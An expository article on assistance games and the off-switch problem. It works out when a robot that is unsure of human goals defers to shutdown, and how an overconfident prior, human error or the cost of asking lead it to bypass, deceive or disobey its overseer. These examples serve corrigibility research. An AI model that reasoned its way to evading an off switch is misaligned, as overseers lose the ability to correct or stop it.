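# How deference in assistance games depends on the prior over human goals

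## What an assistance game is and what has to be specified in one

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system that work towards the person's goal when only the person knows what that goal is. The AI has no separate goal because both receive the same reward, and it has to infer what the person values from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and its first name, which researchers shorten to CIRL. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, the hidden-goal decision process, in which the person is part of the environment rather than a second player.

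Assistance games matter for AI safety because they show that an AI unsure of what people want can expect to do better by letting them stop it, since their decision carries information it lacks. An AI defers when it proposes an action and abides by the person's decision, including a decision to switch it off. Whether a particular AI will defer depends on what its designer specified in the model, particularly its prior over human goals.

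### Fixed objectives and the off switch

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A rational agent is usually defined as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility. AI researchers often speak of reward, which is utility received step by step. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell calls the application of this idea to machines the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it.

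People write down the wrong objectives for machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum robot, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. People can switch off a vacuum robot and reprogram it, but a more capable agent with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its objective once it is switched off. Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

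In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the property such an agent lacks. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

They then posed a smaller puzzle, the shutdown problem, which is to find a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the pressing, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its ordinary work. The obvious attempt is to give the agent utility for its work while the button is up and a fixed utility for shutting down once the button is pressed. Suppose the work is worth 10,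 shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent's expected utility is 7. If it can cut that probability to one tenth by deceiving the programmers, and doing so reduces the value of its work by 1, its expected utility rises to 8.5. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent gains by alarming the programmers into pressing the button. The agent is indifferent at some value between 4 and 20, so it has no reason to resist the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button in working order. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their conditions.

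Russell drops the assumption that the machine has the right objective. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A machine that is certain of its objective would treat a person reaching for its off switch as an obstacle, while a machine built on these principles would treat this as evidence that it was about to do something the person does not want. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough, since such an agent might still resist correction of the rule by which it learns.

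### Inferring goals from behaviour

To represent its uncertainty, the machine needs a hypothesis space, which is a list of the utility functions the person might have, and a prior, which assigns each of them a probability before the machine has seen any evidence. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as it sees evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

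Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of planning, which derives actions from a reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, and suggested rules of thumb for choosing among them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead put a probability distribution over the whole set.

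An assistance game needs a human model, which is an assumption about how likely the human is to take each action under each possible utility function. The usual choice is a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, human, who makes worse mistakes less often. If Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person with goal θ, she chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a; θ)/β). The parameter β sets the amount of noise. When β is near zero, she almost always picks the best action, and when it is very large, she picks almost at random. Some papers multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so that a large β means little noise.

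An example from the CIRL paper shows how much these assumptions matter. The person who runs an office values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q. For simplicity, suppose that θ is either 0.25, so she values staples more, or 0.75, so she values paperclips more. She has time to make two items while a robot watches. If θ is 0.25, two staples are worth 1.5 to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 0.5. With β at 0.5, she makes two staples 67% of the time, one of each 24% of the time, and two paperclips 9% of the time. If θ is 0.75, the figures for two staples and two paperclips are swapped.

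Three robots each observe her make two staples. The first started with even odds and now assigns an 88% probability to her preferring staples. The second started with 10% on staples and reaches only 45%. The third started with even odds but assumed her choices were much noisier, with β at 5, and reaches only 55%. Each robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Given these beliefs, the first makes 90 staples, while the other two hedge by making 50 of each.

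### The game

An assistance game puts this inference inside a decision problem with two players, whom the literature calls the human H and the robot R, even where R is software. The definition in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
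- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step both act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot's choices may depend on all the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, which would reveal θ. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in a solution by tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ.

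In an interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest case of an assistance game and used a morning routine to explain what CIRL adds to inverse reinforcement learning. A robot watches its owner get up, wash and drink coffee. If the robot infers a reward function from this and adopts it as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot maximizes the owner's reward, so it makes the coffee while the owner is washing.

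The second, more fundamental difference is that an owner who knows the robot is watching will behave differently, for instance by showing it where the spare coffee is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if she were alone. In the office example, now with θ allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, a person with θ at 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she were acting alone, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if two staples lead the robot to make 90 more, those are worth 45.9 to her, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint strategy, people with θ anywhere between 41/92 and 51/92 make one of each, while people acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. What the robot can infer from an action therefore depends on whether the person is working or teaching,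 and it has to make an assumption about which she is doing.

### Why the robot cannot simply average

In an ordinary decision process, uncertainty about reward does not change what an agent does. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent with a probability distribution over reward functions does best by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward function. The expected total reward of a fixed policy is the sum of the rewards in each state, weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits that state. These weights do not depend on which reward function is true, so averaging the totals gives the same answer as averaging the rewards first. For example, a robot that must stock the office without having watched anyone, and that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, can act as if it knew that θ is 0.5. It makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50, because 90 of either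 would be worth only 45 on average.

This argument holds only if the robot has no prospect of learning more about the reward. If a human action that depends on θ comes before the robot's move, the robot can act differently depending on whether θ is probably low or probably high, and the weights are no longer the same under every hypothesis. Suppose the robot first watches the person make her two items, with β at 0.5. About three times in four she makes two of a kind, and the robot then makes 90 of that kind, for an expected reward of 62. Otherwise it makes 50 of each. Its overall expected reward is about 59, compared with 50 for the robot that averaged at the outset. Russell considers this flow of information about preferences while the machine is running to be the main difference between his model and the standard one.

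Pressing an off switch is a human action of this kind. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares it with a lightning strike. Lightning strikes whether or not the robot's plan is good, so a robot that waits to see if lightning will disable it gets an average of the outcomes of acting and being off, which can't be better than the better of the two. A person who presses the switch because the plan is bad stops the robot from carrying out bad plans but lets it carry out good ones, which neither always acting nor always being off achieves.

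"The Off-Switch Game" analyzes a one-round assistance game in which the robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human stop it. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of proposing the action minus that of the better of the other two options, all calculated from the robot's own beliefs. The paper proves that Δ is positive if the human is rational and the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. However, once the robot expects no more evidence, it acts on its mean estimate and has no further reason to defer. This problem is called fully updated deference.

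### What the designer has to supply

The designer of an assistance game has to choose a hypothesis space, a prior, a human model and the rules of the game, because the definition does not specify them. The incentive to defer depends on all four.

The hypothesis space limits what the robot can learn. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. If the office needs rubber bands, no value of θ expresses that, and the robot will explain her behaviour as well as it can in terms of paperclips and staples. Russell says that a robot solving an assistance game does people no harm on balance, under assumptions about the prior's support (the set of goals with non-zero probability) and its bias.

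Even when the hypothesis space includes the person's goal, the prior can determine the robot's choice before she acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that can become one of two shapes. At the critical point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that she makes no mistakes and acts as if alone, a side block is twice as likely from someone who wants her shape as from someone who wants the other. If the robot's prior probability for her shape is b, its posterior after a side block is 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, this posterior is below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. It does the same if she puts a block on top. A prior of more than two thirds on the wrong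 shape, which need not look extreme, therefore leaves her no move that would stop the robot.

A different human model removes the obstacle. If the robot expects the person to choose her moves for the information they carry, then in the class of games that Lazarski and Fisac study, she can convey any of the goals, whatever the robot believes at the start. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed CIRL's assumption that the human is rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that an assistance game requires a model of how a person will respond to the AI's actions, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way to train chatbots on people's ratings, does not. Their assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When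 it has built the walls too high and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other blocks above it. It can do this only because its human model connects breaking a block with not wanting it there.

The rules of the game also have to be specified, though they are easy to overlook because they look like a description of the situation. In CIRL, the human knows θ from the start and θ never changes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the first rule and studies a person who is still learning what she likes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops the second and lets the preference change from round to round, even when an adversary chooses it. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if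 the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

A misspecification is an error, unknown to the AI, in the hypothesis space, the prior or the human model. The AI cannot detect it by calculating Δ, because the calculation relies on the faulty input. The calculated Δ can be well above zero even if the AI will in practice ignore the switch or defer to a decision it has misread.

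## Computing the incentive to defer

The off-switch game is short enough to solve by hand. A robot's beliefs about an action and about the human determine whether it will defer and how much it expects to gain by deferring.

### The game and its payoffs

The robot moves first and has one action in mind, which is worth U to the human. Only she knows U. Each of the robot's three moves gives both players the payoff shown here:

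| Robot's move | If she would let it proceed | If she would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action | U | 0 |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once includes every way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. Being off is set to zero only as a reference point, and U measures how much better or worse the action is than being off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), for example, a robot proposes a new risotto recipe to a cook who already has a favourite, and U is the amount by which she prefers the new one.

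U depends on what the human wants and what the action will lead to, so a robot that is certain of U is certain of both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could still make a disastrous choice if it didn't know some fact about the world that she knows.

The robot's belief about U is a probability distribution, and its human model reduces to a single function, π(U), the probability that she lets an action worth U proceed. Proposing the action yields U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. Acting at once has an expected utility of E[U], and switching off has 0. The incentive to defer is therefore

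Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Subtracting the larger of two numbers is the same as taking the smaller of two differences, which gives a more informative version:

Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U] )

The robot has an incentive to defer only if proposing an action is better than both acting at once and switching off. The first term compares proposing with acting at once. These differ only when the human stops the robot, so the term equals the expected harm she prevents minus the expected benefit she gives up. The second term compares proposing with switching off, which differ only when she lets the robot proceed.

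If π is the same for every U, as in the comparison with lightning, Δ is never positive. It can be positive only if the robot believes that the human is, on the whole, more likely to approve better actions.

### A human who makes no mistakes

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper assumes a rational human, who lets the action proceed when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Then π(U)U is always the larger of U and 0, so for any value of U, deferring gives the robot at least as much utility as either acting at once or switching off. The same holds on average, so Δ is never negative, whatever the prior.

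The theorem also states that, with a rational human, Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being harmful and some to it being beneficial. In this case, the first term of the minimum becomes the expected harm of the action, which is the probability that it is harmful times the average harm if it is. The second becomes the expected benefit, calculated in the same way. Δ is the smaller of the two, so it is positive when both are.

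The robot therefore has an incentive to defer only if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The office robot that watched someone make paperclips and staples does not meet this condition. Ninety staples are worth 67.5 to her if she prefers staples and 22.5 if she prefers paperclips. Both values are positive, so the robot expects no gain from an off switch, however unsure it is about which she prefers.

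The theorem concerns the robot's belief about the human, which may be wrong. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a critique that relaxes the game's assumptions one at a time, notes that a robot will still defer if it wrongly believes the human is infallible. But if she mistakenly approves a subtly harmful plan, the robot will carry it out and draw the wrong conclusions about what she values.

A corollary deals with a robot that is certain of U. If it is sure that U equals some number u, there is nothing to average over, and the definition gives

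Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u is zero or more

Δ = uπ(u) if u is negative

Δ cannot be positive in either case. In the first, the robot loses u whenever she stops a good action, and in the second it loses |u| whenever she lets a bad one through. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth 10 and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will stop it by mistake. Then Δ is −0.5, and the robot does better to bypass her. Δ is zero only if the robot is sure that she will make no mistake, and then it is indifferent. The paper's printed formula has the two cases the wrong way round. It would give a Δ of 9.5 in this example, which contradicts both the definition and the corollary itself.

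Benavoli and colleagues prove the same results for a robot that first learns from a set of the human's stated preferences. They also note that a robot that is certain but wrong has as little reason to defer as one that is certain and right, because the result for a robot without uncertainty depends only on its belief having no spread.

### The hotel example

Russell illustrates the theorem in *Human Compatible* with an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in between equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves a booking worth 30 on average and a 40% chance that she refuses, which yields 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The shortcut gives the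 same answer, since a 40% chance of harm times an average harm of 20 is 8.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example with a more confident Rob, which thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel and still prefers to ask, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. The range is still 100 wide, but the worst outcome is a quarter as bad. The probability of harm and the average harm are each a quarter of what they were, so Δ is a sixteenth of what it was.

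If Rob thinks that the booking is worth between 0 and 100, asking and booking are both worth 50, so Δ is zero and the theorem gives Rob no reason to ask. A designer could add a rule that the robot asks whenever it is indifferent, but then it would ask because of the rule and not because of its uncertainty. The theorem also applies when Rob expects Alice to dislike the hotel. If the range is −60 to 40, Rob's best choice without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Rob still proposes the booking.

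The prior therefore matters very little as long as Rob believes Alice is infallible and asking her has no drawback. Suppose the hotel's true value to her is −30. The second Rob gives this no probability, since its prior stops at −10, but it still asks, and she refuses, which avoids the harm. A badly mistaken prior leads to the same behaviour as a good one, provided that it puts some weight on harm. This is the strongest point in favour of the off-switch result, and it depends on both assumptions.

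### Overconfidence and the cost of asking

To see how quickly the incentive shrinks as a robot becomes more confident, it helps to use a smoother belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a normal distribution over U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the robot believes the human to be rational, the definition works out as

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. With a mean of 1, so that the robot always expects the action to do some good, the results are:

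| Standard deviation | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

From the second row to the last, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 4 and Δ falls by a factor of more than 40,000. As long as asking carries no penalty, the drop in Δ doesn't change what the robot does, because Δ is above zero in every row.

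Asking usually has a downside, though, because the human has to read the proposal and think about it while the robot waits. If this lowers the payoff by c, the robot asks only when Δ is greater than c. A c of 0.00001, a hundred-thousandth of what the robot expects the action to be worth, is enough to make the robot in the last row act without asking. In the hotel example, if interrupting Alice lowers the payoff by 1, the first Rob still asks and the second books the room.

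When asking the human reduces utility, an error in the prior can remove deference altogether. Suppose a robot has sixteen reports that an action is worth 1, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent, averaging the reports reduces the standard deviation to 0.25. If all sixteen reports repeat one original source, the standard deviation should stay at 1. A robot that treats the copies as independent will put the chance of harm at about 1 in 32,000, when its evidence supports about 1 in 6. If asking reduces utility by 0.001, the robot will act at once to avoid that loss and forgo a check worth 0.083.

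Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers can't widen the robot's uncertainty without making it somewhat less useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches the evidence, as a condition for deference. Theorem 1 holds without calibration, but calibration becomes important when asking has a downside or when the robot thinks the human may be wrong.

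A robot with no uncertainty is the limiting case. Benavoli and colleagues show that such a robot never defers, even to a rational human, if communication carries any penalty. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots received 30 noisy comparisons from a simulated person and then had to act, do nothing or defer. One robot kept only its single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Communication carried no penalty in these runs, but the simulated people made mistakes, which is enough to stop a robot with no uncertainty from deferring. Three other robots kept at least an approximate measure of their uncertainty and made similar decisions to one another.

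Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for messages. Without that penalty, answering messages would still take the human's time. A robot that maximises her utility should count that time as a loss, and if it is told to ignore the loss, it is no longer maximising her utility.

The burden of asking grows when the game is repeated. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be very safe but practically useless. The optimal robot weighs the benefit of each question against the burden of asking it and sometimes acts without asking, although it still shuts off if told to. A claim that an agent "will defer" may therefore mean that it asks before acting, or only that it obeys when someone intervenes. The calculation of Δ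 is about whether it asks before acting.

Repetition also changes what the robot can infer from a refusal. In a single round, the robot has nothing left to do once the human stops it, so it loses nothing by being off. In a game of 100 rounds, her refusal shows only that this plan is worse than doing nothing. If the robot has a second plan that might be good, it does better to stay on, skip the round and propose that plan next, so it disobeys an instruction to shut down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* restores deference by also letting her answer "wait". If she would have said "wait" whenever another plan was worth trying, then an order to shut off implies that no other plan is worth trying, and the robot has no reason to resist.

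### Good's theorem and agents that avoid information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning behind Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to a known result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of that result in 1967. He showed that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and expects to do better if the evidence might change its choice. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, sum up the proof by saying that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. The first hotel example shows what this means:

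| | Alice approves (60%) | Alice refuses (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 30 | 0 | 18 |

If Rob doesn't ask, it has to pick a single row, so the best it can get is the larger of the first two averages, 10. If it asks, it can pick the better row in each column, for an average of 18.

Evidence is free, in Good's sense, if getting it changes neither the options nor their values. Neth notes that this condition may fail if Rob's proposal changes what Alice wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions, including that the agent's actions do not change the probabilities of the states it is unsure about. That condition can fail when other people react to what the agent does.

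Deferring also differs from learning, because Good's agent sees the evidence and then chooses freely, while a robot that defers is bound by the human's answer. This difference disappears if the human is infallible, since the robot would choose whatever she chose anyway. If she can make mistakes, the robot may want to hear her answer without being bound by it.

Neth argues that some AI agents would not value information even when it is free, because they would not meet Good's assumptions about how an agent decides and learns. One such agent might give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(x) = x², an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth 0.5² × $10 = $2.50 to an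 agent that values money linearly, so it would rather have $5 for certain.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a lottery with 100 tickets to show how such an agent can prefer ignorance. The safe option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. With r(x) = x², the agent values the risky option at about $990, so it picks the safe one. If it could first learn whether its ticket is among the first eleven, it would switch to the risky option on learning that it is, because that option would then be worth about $1,653. Otherwise both options would pay $1,000. Learning this is therefore equivalent to taking the risky option, so the agent prefers not to know, because it currently values that option at about $10 less than the safe one.

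Agents can also avoid information if they lack the evidence to settle on one probability and use a range instead. Bradley and Steele imagine ten black and ten white marbles divided between two urns, ten to each urn, in unknown proportions. A coin toss picks an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. An agent that follows the gamma-maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value, would then decline the bet and get 0, so it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive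 rule, under which an agent may avoid free evidence but never has to.

Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may refuse evidence if it doubts that it will update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives the example of Ann, who can watch one toss of a coin with an unknown bias before betting on the next. If she updates by Bayes' rule, she will think the second toss has a two-thirds chance of matching the first, and will make a modest bet worth 1/3. But she might read too much into the first toss and make a reckless bet, which before the toss she values at −2. If she thinks the chance of this is more than one in seven, she expects to do better by not looking. This is true even if she would in fact update correctly, because her choice depends on her doubt. Neth expects advanced AI agents to have such doubts, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable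 in general and any physical system can malfunction.

These cases are less of a problem for Theorem 1 than for Good's theorem. A robot that binds itself to the decision of an infallible human gets the larger of U and 0, whatever U is. No other option does better, so even an agent that weights risks or uses a range of probabilities has no reason to reject this one. Campbell-Moore and Salow, following Buchak, trace the avoidance of evidence to the risk that it will mislead, but an infallible answer cannot mislead. Iskandar (2026) proves in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that perfect information never has negative value under gamma-maximin. Alice's answer does not reveal the exact value of U, but Rob only needs to know which option is better, which her answer does reveal.

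Doubt about updating can stop Rob from asking even if Alice is infallible. Suppose the second Rob will make its own decision after hearing her answer, and thinks there is a 2% chance that it will mistake a yes for a no. Asking is then worth 0.98 × 40.5, or about 39.7, which is less than the 40 it expects from booking at once. Neth points out that aversion to information matters only if the robot decides for itself after hearing the answer. If Alice's decision takes effect automatically, Rob does not have to interpret it, and asking is worth 40.5 again.

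## Checking what the agent believes about human mistakes

The off-switch theorem assumes that Alice always answers in line with her own interests. Then Rob's prior hardly matters, because any prior that gives some probability to harm leads Rob to ask, at least when asking takes no time. If Alice might answer wrongly, asking has a drawback even when it takes no time, since she may turn down a booking she would have enjoyed. Rob then has to weigh the bad bookings she would stop against the good ones she would stop by mistake, and its prior determines both weights.

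### The highest error rate an agent will accept

Let G be the action's expected benefit and L its expected harm, each a probability times an average size, as before. The robot's mean estimate of U is G − L, so it expects the action to be good if G is greater than L.

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot proposes the action, it keeps a share 1 − ε of the expected benefit and suffers a share ε of the expected harm, so proposing is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Acting at once is worth G − L. Proposing is therefore better than acting by

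L − ε(G + L)

An infallible human would save the robot the whole of L. Her mistakes reduce this by εG in good actions stopped and εL in bad actions let through. A robot that expects the action to be good defers only if

ε < L/(G + L)

If the robot expects the action to be bad, its best alternative is to switch itself off, and the same steps give a limit of G/(G + L). Above that limit the robot does nothing, which is a fairly safe way to fail. The first limit therefore matters more for safety. It is always below one half, and it falls towards zero as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

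The first Rob thought the hotel was worth between −40 and 60 to Alice. Its G is 18 and its L is 8, so it asks as long as it thinks she errs less than 8/26, or about 31%, of the time. The second Rob thought the hotel was worth between −10 and 90. Its G is 40.5 and its L is 0.5, and it stops asking at an error rate of about 1.2%, a figure that Neth worked out. Sliding the same 100-point range up and down gives the limit for other priors:

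| Rob's range for the booking | Probability of harm | Highest error rate at which Rob asks |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 31% |
| −30 to 70 | 30% | 16% |
| −20 to 80 | 20% | 5.9% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 0.01% |

For any error rate above zero, some prior is confident enough to stop Rob from asking.

A bad prior can now do damage that it could not do before. Suppose the hotel is really worth −30 to Alice and she errs 2% of the time. Both Robs model her errors correctly and differ only in their priors over her tastes. The first Rob asks, and she refuses 98 times in 100, so the average loss is 0.6. The second Rob books the room without asking and loses 30.

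One could reply that the second Rob is right not to ask, given its beliefs. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers cannot write down a correct reward function, and the game seemed to make one unnecessary. Neth presumes that a correct prior is just as hard to write down. He applies this to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is fairly sure people would accept this, and slightly unsure whether it would understand their answer, goes ahead without asking.

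An error rate of 1% or 2% is a modest assumption. Neth notes that Rob might mishear Alice over a noisy channel, or that she might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. Strategic answers are less of a worry in an assistance game. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in a version where the human's mistakes are not random, she does best by reporting her preferences honestly, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. That removes one motive for lying, but noise and self-deception can still cause errors.

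### Deferring, and listening before deciding

Once Alice can make mistakes, being bound by her answer (deferring) is worth less than hearing it and then deciding (listening). In Neth's example, with an error rate of 2%, the second Rob values deferring at 39.68 and listening at 40. Booking at once is also worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said.

Before asking, this Rob expects Alice to say no 11.6% of the time. Correct refusals of a bad hotel account for 9.8 percentage points of this, and mistaken refusals of a good one for the other 1.8. When Alice says no, Rob therefore thinks there is an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel. It still books the room, because it expects the booking to be worth 45 if she likes the hotel and −5 if she doesn't, which gives an expected value of about 2.8.

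A robot that listens overrides a refusal when εG is greater than (1 − ε)L, that is, when ε exceeds the same limit as before, L/(G + L). Above that limit, a robot that must obey the answer avoids asking, while a robot free to ignore the answer asks and then ignores it. Anyone testing an agent for deference therefore has to refuse some of its proposals and see what it does next, since an agent that always asks may still ignore the answer.

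### Which mistakes matter

People seldom stop good actions exactly as often as they allow bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows a different error rate for each mistake and lets the robot hold any belief about U. It models a fallible human as a rational player who, with some probability, has the opposite utility function. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case.

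G and L combine the first three. If a is the probability that she stops a good action and b is the probability that she lets a bad one through, proposing is worth (1 − a)G − bL, and so

Δ = min( (1 − b)L − aG, (1 − a)G − bL )

The printed theorem instead multiplies the loss by the probability that she stops a bad action, although the proof correctly uses the probability that she lets it through. The corollary, which compares acting at once with proposing, is also wrong as printed. Its condition for preferring to act at once can never hold, so the robot would never bypass anyone.

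For the second Rob, the first term is 0.5(1 − b) − 40.5a. If Alice never refuses a good hotel but approves half of the bad ones, the term is 0.25, and Rob asks her. If she catches every bad hotel but refuses 2% of the good ones, it is −0.31, and Rob books without asking. A confident agent therefore defers to a careless supervisor but bypasses an overcautious one. Many organisations would tell a safety supervisor to refuse when in doubt, which makes her overcautious in this sense.

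Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of human error, but when errors are measured by a plain error rate, it holds only if the human is equally likely to err at large and small stakes. A noisily rational human errs mostly when little is at stake, so she fails this condition. Suppose Alice lets a booking worth U proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), with β = 6.6. She refuses a hotel worth 5 about a third of the time and one worth 50 about once in 2,000 times. Across the second Rob's whole range, she is wrong about 8% of the time. This is far above the 1.2% limit, yet Rob still narrowly prefers to defer to her.

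Her unweighted error rates are 5% on good hotels and 33% on bad ones. Putting them into the formula gives −1.7, which wrongly implies that Rob would book at once. The formula works if a is the share of G that she would give up (0.9%) and b is the share of L that she would let through (27%). Estimates of a supervisor's reliability should therefore weight each mistake by how much value it loses.

### The formula for a normal belief

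Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper shows how the robot's uncertainty trades off against human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a normal belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the probability of approval rises as the action gets better. C is a correction, in which the human overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping the robot when μ is positive or by letting it proceed when μ is negative. The proof uses the fact that E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′] when U is normally distributed. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 from this gives the two terms of the formula.

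The first term is the benefit of corrections that depend on how good the action is. It grows with the robot's variance and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the balance with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible to give a passenger that young an obvious way to turn the car off. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so σ is small and μ is large. The toddler can't judge the driving, so the slope is close to zero. If the trip is worth 10 and the toddler would press the button half the time whatever the car did, the first term is zero, the second is 5, and Δ is −5. Bypassing the human is the right decision here, and a designer who wanted a car that always obeyed its passenger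 would have to abandon this approach.

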